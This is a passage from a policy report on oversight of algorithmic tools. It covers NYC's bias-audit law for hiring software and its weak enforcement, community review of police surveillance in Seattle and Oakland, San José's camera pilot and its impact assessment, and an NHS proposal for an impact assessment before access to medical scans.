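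A tool counts if it uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the city's three tests for this, any one of which is enough: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or supported by other evidence.

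Whether the law applies therefore depends on how an employer uses the software as well as on what the software does. For example, a retailer that gives an applicant's software score a weight of 40%, and the interview and work experience 30% each, would need an audit. A rival that uses the same product but gives the score 30% and the interview 40% probably wouldn't, as long as it never uses the score alone to decide whom to interview. Applicants to either company cannot see the weights.

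An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the company or the result. However, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, as online platforms do under the Digital Services Act. The employer must then post a summary of the audit "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. The city keeps no central collection of these summaries.

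Employers must also tell candidates that they will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, but Wright and colleagues explain that the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one protecting disabled people, requires an alternative.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so the cost of ignoring it is hard to predict. The law also does not require employers to consult applicants or employees, or to change or stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

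### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the highest rate among the groups in that category. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30% ÷ 40%, or 0.75.

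US regulators and employers have long compared such ratios with 0.8, under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intends it. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate and does not prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

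With groups this small, the ratio can move above or below 0.8 by chance. If the tool had selected two more women, their ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, which can hide differences among the top candidates. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio for getting an interview is 0.33, which the audit would not have to report.

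Employers may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because percentages based on a handful of people are unreliable. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of all impact ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups. The required audits also don't cover age or disability.

Employers also do not have to publish the same figures for human recruiters. If managers at the same company would have picked 40 men and 25 women, their ratio would be 0.63, and a woman who avoided the software because its ratio was 0.75 would have reduced her chances.

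### Searching 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked for these documents as if they were applying for jobs. Wright and colleagues had randomly selected 391 employers from a longer list, mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. After an hour's training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

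The students saved anything that might be relevant, and the researchers checked it. Only 31% of the documents saved as possible audits were audits. The researchers also had the consumer organisation Consumer Reports email the employers to ask what the search had missed, which produced two more audits.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
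| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **391** | **18 (5%)** | **13 (3%)** |

Only 11 employers had published both. Seven had an audit without a visible notice, and two had a notice without an audit.

The students probably undercounted the notices, because an employer may email its notice to people who apply, and the students did not submit applications. Four months was also early for an auditing industry that barely existed before the law. Companies that recruit Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

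Counts that did not depend on this sample were also low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research that found 19 published audits in the law's first six months. According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, a crowd-sourced list later reached 25 companies, two of which had removed their audits.

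The documents that existed were hard to find and use. The students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Some employers put them in the website's footer and others among the careers FAQs, often near similar-looking privacy notices and diversity reports. Several posted the same audit as their software vendor, so the 18 audits included only 13 different documents. None explained the results well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply, and employers aren't required to explain that a lower ratio is worse.

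### Null compliance

The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing from 95% of these employers, and they do not conclude that those employers were breaking the law. The right-hand column below shows how the law's requirements apply to each reason.

| Why the students might have found nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
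| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is keeping it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends its notice by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the audit must be conspicuous |

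An outsider can't tell which of these applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the documents are absent and nobody outside the company has the information to say whether it had to publish them. The term describes what the public can know, not whether the employer is in fact complying.

Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot calculate a compliance rate. If 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 published audits would put the compliance rate at 90%. If 360 did, the rate would be 5%. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, which makes the 90% figure hard to believe. But those surveys don't measure how much weight employers give to the software's results, so they don't show how many employers the law covers.

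Counting the published audits has a similar problem, because an audit doesn't prove that the law required one. Some employers may publish out of caution or to look good. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law.

Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's answer. An employer can also sometimes avoid an audit by giving the software less weight in its hiring decisions. This can be a good outcome if managers actually rely on the score less, but it achieves nothing if they only change the written policy and still hire whoever scores highest.

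### Why the published results look so good

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. These figures may make hiring software look fairer than it is. In *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to post the audit.

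One employer had published an audit but removed it before the students began searching. An archived copy showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not reply to the researchers, so the reason for the removal is unknown, but it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

A company with a bad result has a motive to hide it. A rejected applicant or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could use a published ratio of 0.75 to start building a discrimination case, and no federal rule protects companies for disclosures made under a local law. Wright and colleagues calculate that a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year in city penalties, and argue that a federal or private lawsuit could cost far more. The settlement they cite is weak evidence for this, because the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid the EEOC only $365,000 over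 software that automatically rejected older applicants. But a company has little reason to worry about the city's maximum penalty if it expects the city never to enforce the law against it.

### The Comptroller's audit

The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, covers enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of its findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. State auditors interviewed city officials, read DCWP's procedures, made test complaints, and repeated its review of 32 companies' audits.

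The state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the 32 companies, where DCWP had found one problem. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, although it had an arrangement with that office for technical help. DCWP had admitted that it had little technical expertise.

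One company could account for several of the 17 potential violations, and nobody had fully investigated them, so they do not prove that 17 companies broke the law. A larger limitation is that DCWP took the 32 companies from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had already published audits. The review therefore left out companies that use a covered tool but publish no audit, which are the ones most likely to be breaking the law.

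The auditors also tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, but most of their calls never reached DCWP. RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that three of the 12 calls got through, and that there were only two real complaints in two years. The helpline sent some callers to the wrong agency and told one to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

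DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, more use of the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. However, it declined to research why so few people complain, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

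The promises would mainly improve what happens after a complaint arrives, but with only two complaints in two years, the agency would rarely use even a perfect procedure. Its point about non-compliance is also weak, because it would have to search for the kind of evidence it lacks.

### Waiting for complaints

Enforcement that relies on complaints works reasonably well when people can see the problem, such as rats in a restaurant. A rejected applicant usually receives a short email or no reply. She should learn from the notice that software scored her application, so if the employer skips both the notice and the audit, she doesn't know she has grounds to complain. Even if she suspects that software rejected her, she would have to guess how much weight the employer gave to the score.

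Employers that publish audits are the most exposed under this system, because a flawed audit gives regulators, journalists and rejected applicants something to examine. A company that posts nothing looks the same as one that uses no hiring software. The city's review of 32 companies made this worse by checking only those that had posted audits. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a client to publish nothing if it is unclear whether the law covers the client's tool.

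Sources disagree about how far DCWP could investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP was at least able to review the 32 companies' published audits. Asking a hundred large employers what software they use, and how, would be a bigger step but would address the harder part of the problem.

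### Changes in 2026

The agency now has more capacity to take that step. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner early in 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), The Chief's report on an October City Council hearing, says Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

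The publication duty seems unchanged. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August, still describes the yearly audit, the posted summary and the notice, and mentions no amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how these and other algorithmic tools affect employees. The report could help show how common the tools are, the figure missing from any estimate of compliance.

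Even with better enforcement, employers would still have discretion over whether the law covers their software. An investigator who suspected a violation would have to establish how much weight managers gave a score in past decisions, and might have to rely on the managers' memories.

### Deciding who has to publish

Wright and colleagues would base the law's scope on the software's purpose. Any system that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer claims to use it. Investigators could then establish whether the law applies by looking at the product. However, the law would cover many more employers, including a small shop that uses a job site's automatic ranking twice a year, and a yearly audit would be expensive for it. Auditing the vendor's product once would be cheaper, but the city cannot regulate software companies based elsewhere as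 it does employers within its borders. Wright and colleagues also want a central repository of audits in a standard format, and figures for human screening.

A less expensive option would be to require a short public statement from every employer that uses software to score applicants. An employer that considers itself exempt would have to name the product and explain why, much as Canada's immigration department lists some of its tools as not requiring an assessment. Some employers would lie or make mistakes, but DCWP could check the statements, and rejected applicants would know that the employer used such software and could question any claim to be exempt.

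Other states have moved away from audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but replaces the audit with a more detailed notice. Employers there may still want to test their tools, because courts can consider anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

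Connecticut's notice covers more than New York's, including the product's name and data sources. But it applies only where the software's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so employers will again be the first to decide whether they have anything to disclose.

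## Assessments that residents and patients take part in

New York's hiring law lets employers decide in private whether they have anything to publish. Seattle and Oakland give city departments much less discretion over surveillance technology. Departments must describe a surveillance system in public, a panel of residents reviews it, and elected councillors vote on whether the city may use it. Two other projects, in San José and in England's National Health Service (NHS), tried to involve people in assessing a technology that might affect them.

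### Two cities that vote on surveillance

Seattle's Surveillance Ordinance took effect in September 2017. According to Government Technology, a department that wants a new surveillance technology must write a surveillance impact report, which covers the rules for using it, the data it will collect and the staff who will operate it. The city posts the report for public comment and then sends the final draft to the Community Surveillance Working Group. The group has six weeks to write its own assessment of the effects on privacy and civil liberties, including any unequal effects on communities of colour and other marginalised groups. The city's chief technology officer responds to the group's recommendations, and everything goes to the city council.

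The City of Seattle's *Surveillance Working Group Announcement* (2021) reproduces the group's membership rules. At least five of the seven members must represent organisations that serve communities historically subject to disproportionate surveillance, such as immigrants and religious minorities. This requirement puts into law the argument that the groups most at risk should have reserved places. The council may vote without the group's assessment if it has not been delivered after eight weeks.

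Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has nine seats, seven of them for council districts, according to its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). The commission reviews proposed technologies and the policies for using them. City staff must also write a yearly report on each approved technology, and the commission reviews the report before the council does, according to the *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2025).

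| | Seattle | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the body | Seven members: the mayor appoints four and the council three | Nine seats: seven for districts, one at-large, one for the mayor's representative |
| What it produces | A written assessment of each new surveillance technology | Recommendations on technologies, policies and yearly reports |
| Does its advice bind? | No | No |
| Contested proposal | Street cameras and software to combine their feeds | A new contract for licence plate readers, with added cameras |
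| The body's advice | Against any pilot (2024) | Against the new policy, 4–2 (2025) |
| The council's vote | 7–1 in favour | 7–1 in favour, with added safeguards |

The councils themselves can refuse a technology, so both cities go further than Canada's federal government, where only the highest-risk systems need permission from outside the department.

### Seattle's street cameras

In early 2024 the Seattle Police Department proposed cameras for several streets with high crime, and software for a "Real-Time Crime Center". The software would show camera feeds, emergency calls, officers' locations and police records on one screen. At a hearing on 12 February, recorded in the City of Seattle's *Public Hearing* (2024), a resident asked whether this would be a second crime centre, as the police had had one since 2015. The police replied that the new product would replace the old one.

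The working group did not support a pilot of either the cameras or the software, according to The Urbanist, a local news site. The police had said they might use software to recognise objects and clothing, which the group called a "slippery slope". The group's co-chair told The Urbanist that it would be better to limit such searches to a defined list of items. He added that outsiders would find it difficult to know whether the software could do things the police had not listed.

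The council approved both parts in October 2024. Northwest Asian Weekly's *CCTV cameras coming to Seattle's crime hotspots* (2024) reports the arguments on each side. Councilmember Rob Saka said the cameras would help a short-staffed department solve crimes faster. Tanya Woo described struggling businesses in the Chinatown-International District that had spent thousands of dollars on their own cameras. Tammy Morales cast the only vote against, worried for immigrants and LGBTQ people. Residents of the same neighbourhoods could reasonably have taken either side, so in voting against the working group, the council did not necessarily go against the people the group was meant to represent.

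The council did attach conditions in the City of Seattle's *An Ordinance relating to surveillance technology implementation*. The police must report each year how many subpoenas, warrants and records requests they receive for camera footage. The council also asked them to include a term in the software contract requiring the vendor to challenge any warrant or subpoena for the centre's data. These conditions address some of the dangers to immigrants and to people seeking abortions, although the ordinance does not attribute the conditions to the working group. The ordinance also directs the police to study whether other parts of the city should get cameras, which is hard to reconcile with the advice not to start.

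The ordinance also provided for evaluations at the end of 2025 and 2026, after which the city would decide whether to continue, change or stop the pilot.

### An expansion without a new assessment

The crime centre opened on 20 May 2025. On 9 September, before the first evaluation was due, the council voted 7–2 to put cameras in three more areas. In a second 7–2 vote, it gave the police access to 145 traffic cameras. The votes followed three hours of comments from more than 100 people, most of them opposed, according to KUOW's *Seattle expands video surveillance despite public concerns about potential abuse* (2025).

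The working group wrote no assessment this time. The ordinance treats a change to an approved technology as a "material update", which needs a council vote but not a new review. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025) records only that the group "received notification". The city's Community Police Commission and Office for Civil Rights raised concerns, and the police chief sent the council a memorandum about them two days before the vote.

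Seattle's law is otherwise demanding, but it has a serious gap: a department can submit a small pilot for full review and then enlarge it with only a council vote. The expansion was more than a technical adjustment, since it cost $1.025 million, about two-thirds of the $1.5 million budgeted for the pilot. Seattle could close the gap by asking the working group for a short supplement whenever a department adds locations or sources of data.

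City watchdogs later found problems that such a supplement might have caught. On 30 September 2026, Seattle's Office of Inspector General reported that the police and city leaders "did not sufficiently consider integration of private cameras" in the impact reports, as quoted in *OIG analysis of Seattle's surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026) on the activist news site Through the Static. The city auditor published a separate review the same week. *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that, between them, the two offices found that the crime centre was streaming traffic cameras without authorisation and that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data.

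By then Katie Wilson, a new mayor who had campaigned against surveillance, had paused most of the expansion and hired the Policing Project at New York University to audit the crime centre. The auditors published 19 recommendations on 9 November but took no position on whether the city should expand the system. *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) describes a network of more than 500 cameras that officers could view directly, and about 900 private ones whose owners had agreed to share footage on request.

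The auditors found only "thin" evidence that this kind of surveillance helps the police prevent or solve crime. The department credited the centre with supporting 17 homicide investigations in 2025 and helping to close ten of them. But it counted any action by an analyst as support, even a glance at one camera that showed nothing useful. The figure therefore shows how often staff used the system, but very little about how many homicides the police would have failed to solve without it.

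Wilson announced the next day that the expansion would go ahead. *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the mayor accepted that no controlled experiment proved the cameras' value, but was persuaded by conversations with officers and by the staff shortage. The city plans to adopt many of the recommendations, but Wilson's announcement left out the most ambitious one, which would require officers to get a warrant before searching old footage to trace a person's past movements.

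The mayor's reason was that the police don't use the centre in this way, and a police spokesman agreed, saying that following someone from camera to camera would be cumbersome. But the auditors had described officers going back through footage to do that. Even if the police are right, this is a poor argument against the recommendation, because the rule wouldn't restrict their current work and would start to matter when the software made tracking easier.

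### Oakland's licence plate readers

Oakland already had about 290 cameras, supplied by Flock Safety, that read licence plates. In 2025 its police department asked for a new two-year contract that would add up to 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and would allow the department to add feeds from private cameras. The department needed a new policy before it could use private feeds, so the plan went to the Privacy Advisory Commission.

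In October the commission voted 4–2 to advise the council against the policy, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. The commissioners objected mainly on privacy grounds. News reports that summer had described police in other states searching Flock data to help federal immigration officers, and Oakland is a "sanctuary city" that limits its cooperation with immigration enforcement.

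The proposal then went to the council's Public Safety Committee. About 200 people signed up to speak at its November meeting, according to KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate*. The committee split 2–2, so the proposal failed to advance. Two privacy commissioners had resigned a week earlier, and one then sued the police department, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*.

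Another committee then fast-tracked the contract, and in December, about a month after the defeat, the full council approved it 7–1 following a four-hour discussion. Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) names Carroll Fife as the only opponent, so Rowena Brown, who had voted against the plan in committee, must have changed sides.

The version that passed had more protections. Particle News' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License Plate Camera Network* reports that it bans sharing data with immigration authorities or for out-of-state investigations into abortion and gender care. Any new data-sharing needs two separate approvals, independent auditors must check the system every quarter, and the city must seek competing bids within 18 months.

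The council rejected the commission's conclusion but acted on its main concern. The commission's influence is impossible to isolate, because councillors had also heard from hundreds of residents and were facing a lawsuit. Still, the commission's vote came first and put the objection on record, and the tie in committee gave opponents time to bargain. The bans will do little without the quarterly audits, since the lawsuit alleged improper sharing under the rules the city already had.

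The police soon asked to widen the reasons for which officers may search the Flock data, and the request was before the council in July 2026. According to a staff report quoted in a resident's comment in the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology*, staff "did not complete a comprehensive Racial Equity Impact Analysis" of the change. As in Seattle, a system that went through a full public fight the first time may face a lighter assessment when its uses grow.

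### What advisory panels can change

Kaminski and Malgieri trace the new legal interest in consulting people affected by AI partly to a shift towards involving communities in how American police are governed. They cite Julian Clark and Barry Friedman's *Community Advisory Boards: What Works and What Doesn't* (2020), which draws lessons from a national study of such boards.

The Seattle and Oakland panels improve on a board that simply meets the police chief every few months, because they have a fixed role before a vote and advise politicians who can refuse the department. Seattle's group must also give its reasons in writing. These features seem to have led to delay, publicity and amendments, but not to a refusal in either case above.

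Two contested votes probably understate what such panels do. The Oakland commission often agrees with the police. In April 2026, for example, it recommended a technology to the council after finding that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil rights were safe, according to the Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026). At the same meeting, the police agreed to add information to a report about whether they had broken the city's surveillance policy. A department that expects a hostile hearing may also rewrite or abandon a plan. Nobody has counted how often this happens, and council votes would not show it.

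Okidegbe's proposal to give communities a veto over algorithms used in criminal justice would have changed the outcome in both cities. But seven appointees of the mayor and council would then have overruled an elected council, which is hard to defend with the democratic argument for participation. A more modest rule would require a council that rejects the panel's advice to answer it point by point, as Seattle already asks its chief technology officer to do.

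### San José's search for tents and lived-in vehicles

In July 2023 San José's council told city staff to find out whether cameras and software could help enforce a 72-hour limit on street parking. From December 2023, city employees periodically drove a vehicle with a camera through one district (Hammon, 2024, *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps*). Several companies used the footage to train software to detect ordinary street problems, such as potholes, dumped rubbish and obstructions in bicycle lanes, as well as tents and vehicles with people living in them.

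Lived-in vehicles are difficult to recognise because an empty camper van parked outside a house looks much like one that is somebody's home. The signs discussed in the pilot included covered windows, towels hung for privacy and rubbish outside. One company's system flagged ten vehicles as lived-in from one day's footage of two streets, according to Guardian reporting reproduced on Tomorrow's World Today. The system would probably also have needed to scan streets often to see which vehicles had moved. The poorest residents would therefore have been watched most closely, and hanging up a towel for privacy would have made a family easier to find.

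The city's digital privacy office had expected objections and was already working with AIMLab, a group at Data & Society, on an algorithmic impact assessment in which community organisations could respond to the pilot and influence what it covered. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) gives AIMLab's own account of what happened.

Many residents feared that the city would use the system to punish people instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know its purpose, since detecting an occupied vehicle could lead to a fine, a safety check or a visit from a social worker. They also talked about high rents, long waiting lists for shelters and a lack of support for people with mental illness. A technical evaluation would have left these subjects out, because better detection would not shorten a waiting list, but they affect whether the system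 could help anyone. If the shelters are full, finding more occupied vehicles mostly gives the city more people to move on.

While the assessment was still under way, the Guardian ran a front-page article by Todd Feathers that called the pilot the first project of its kind in the country. The public reacted angrily, and staff told another news site that they would reassess the pilot. The city then dropped lived-in vehicles, encampments and "vehicle blight" from its goals and turned to road safety.

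Young and Kneese conclude that the article did more than their assessment to make the city act. The article raised many of the same concerns, but it reached far more people and put pressure on the city's leaders. They argue that assessments rarely come with any means of compelling an organisation to follow them. Their conclusion about the article deserves some weight because it is unflattering to them and the order of events supports it.

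This case is weaker as a general comparison between journalism and assessment. The assessment had not finished when the story appeared, so nobody knows what the city would have done with the findings. City staff had invited the assessors and heard residents' worries directly, which may have made them more willing to change course. Newspapers also can't be relied on to cover every case. The first city to look for homeless people with AI makes the front page, but later ones probably won't, and their residents would still need someone to ask what the system was for.

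The assessment also gave the city something to do instead, because road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the sessions. An angry article can lead a city to stop, but staff are less likely to learn from it what people would like them to detect. Without the assessment, San José might have cancelled everything, or kept the cameras and changed only the description.

City staff told the researchers that conducting the assessment in public, or posting it earlier, could have addressed some of the concerns in the article. That seems likely for questions about the system's purpose. But publication might only have made people angry sooner, because explaining a search for occupied vehicles would not have made it popular. Even that would have been an improvement, particularly if the argument had taken place before the filming started.

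Young and Kneese want future assessors to hold open sessions and publish early findings, while keeping some sessions private for the people most at risk. They also want assessors to report directly to senior decision-makers and to build links with journalists and advocacy groups. They acknowledge that the last idea has a drawback. Assessors usually need the developer's or the city's cooperation to see a system, and a city that expects them to brief reporters may refuse them access.

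The researchers heard concerns mainly from residents working for immigrant rights, while the city separately contacted organisations that represent homeless people. Nobody living in a vehicle appears in the account. The participants seem to have understood the main danger anyway, but someone living in a van might have explained which signs the software would get wrong, or what happens after a person's home is towed.

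San José has kept working on detecting potholes and illegal dumping, and has met a milder form of the same difficulty. In an article, Data-Smart City Solutions, at Harvard, asks how the city can know that what it detects matches what each neighbourhood needs. Records of residents' requests show where people complain, which may not be where the most potholes are. A city that sets its priorities from those records will favour neighbourhoods where residents are used to getting an answer.

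### Patients and access to medical scans

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed an assessment that, unlike San José's, has some power over the outcome. The NHS was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans for developing AI. Under the institute's proposal, researchers and companies that wanted the scans for research or to train a medical product would first have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment.

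The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) sets out the main steps in this order:

1. In a "reflexive exercise", the team considers for itself what its system might do to people.
2. The team takes part in a participatory workshop, where patients and members of the public discuss the project.
3. A data access committee decides whether the team may have the images.
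4. The assessment becomes public.
5. The team keeps the assessment up to date as the project develops.

Suppose a company wants 200,000 chest scans to train software that picks out urgent cases. Its engineers might list missed tumours as the main harm. A patient at the workshop could ask what happens to patients the software marks as not urgent, and how long they will wait. The company could then promise to measure waiting times for that group, and the committee could ask to see the promise before releasing any scans.

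The best part of the design is that the workshop comes before the decision, while the company still needs the committee's approval. The Wyoming gas company in the first section took its environmental study seriously for the same reason. The committee is also separate from the applicant, so the company doesn't judge its own assessment, whereas a controller usually does under the GDPR. Patients still have no vote, and the design would work badly if the committee treated the workshop as a formality.

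Publication comes after the decision, which protects a company's plans while it applies but means the wider public cannot influence the result. A patient group that was not at the workshop would read about a project that already had its data. Publication could help later applicants, who could see what the committee had accepted.

It is doubtful whether anyone has used the full process. According to NHS slides in Ipsos' *NHS AI Lab Dialogue* (2022), a trial began in spring 2022, and NHS AI Lab's *Governing the use of data for AI* mentions the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database, an existing collection, as one place for it. The larger platform was still a proposal when the institute designed the assessment. No completed assessment from the trial appears to be public, nor does any evaluation of what patients changed. The design is a sensible answer to the problem of leverage, but there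 is no evidence yet that it works.

### Money, time and volunteers

Participation often costs little money because the participants are unpaid. Briefly's *Oakland council committee rejects Flock surveillance camera expansion* describes Oakland's commission as a volunteer board. If 100 people attended all of Seattle's three-hour comment session in 2025, they gave 300 hours in total, and each could speak for less than two minutes. People with evening shifts or small children would have found it harder to attend.

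Paying participants would not be very expensive. If the imaginary county paid 12 housing benefit applicants $50 an hour for a three-hour workshop, it would spend $1,800. Recruitment, interpreters and staff time would probably add several times as much. Expert scrutiny costs far more. The Policing Project's audit of Seattle's crime centre cost about $500,000, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras* (2026), or nearly half the price of the new cameras. The money paid for access and expertise that residents don't have, but a city could not afford such an audit for every technology.

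Unpaid seats are also hard to fill. By June 2021 Seattle's working group had only four members left and would lose its quorum if one was absent (Community Surveillance Working Group, *Surveillance Working Group Minutes*, 2021). Only two of the four came from community organisations, though the ordinance calls for at least five such members. When the city recruited again in 2023, it received two applications after about three months of outreach (Community Surveillance Working Group, *Meeting Agenda & Minutes*, 2023). Oakland's commission had two empty seats in September 2025, before the two resignations. Only five members voted at its June 2026 meeting (Privacy Advisory Commission, *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission's Agenda*, 2026).

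A rule about who should sit on a panel therefore achieves little if nobody wants to serve. People are unlikely to volunteer for months of unpaid work if they could then lose the vote 7–1. Paying members might help. So might reducing their workload, because no volunteer panel could examine every system a city owns as closely as the Dutch researchers examined one welfare tool.

Seattle tried to review nearly all of its surveillance technologies. Its original list had 28 that departments were already using, and the city finished assessing them only in 2024, seven years after the ordinance took effect. At six weeks each, the working group's reviews alone would have taken more than three years if done one at a time, so the city handled the technologies in batches. In September 2024 it removed 16 technologies from the list because departments had retired them or they no longer met the city's definition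 of surveillance. Volunteers had spent part of their time on systems that the city soon decided it did not need to review, and a year later they had no formal role in the decision to expand the cameras.
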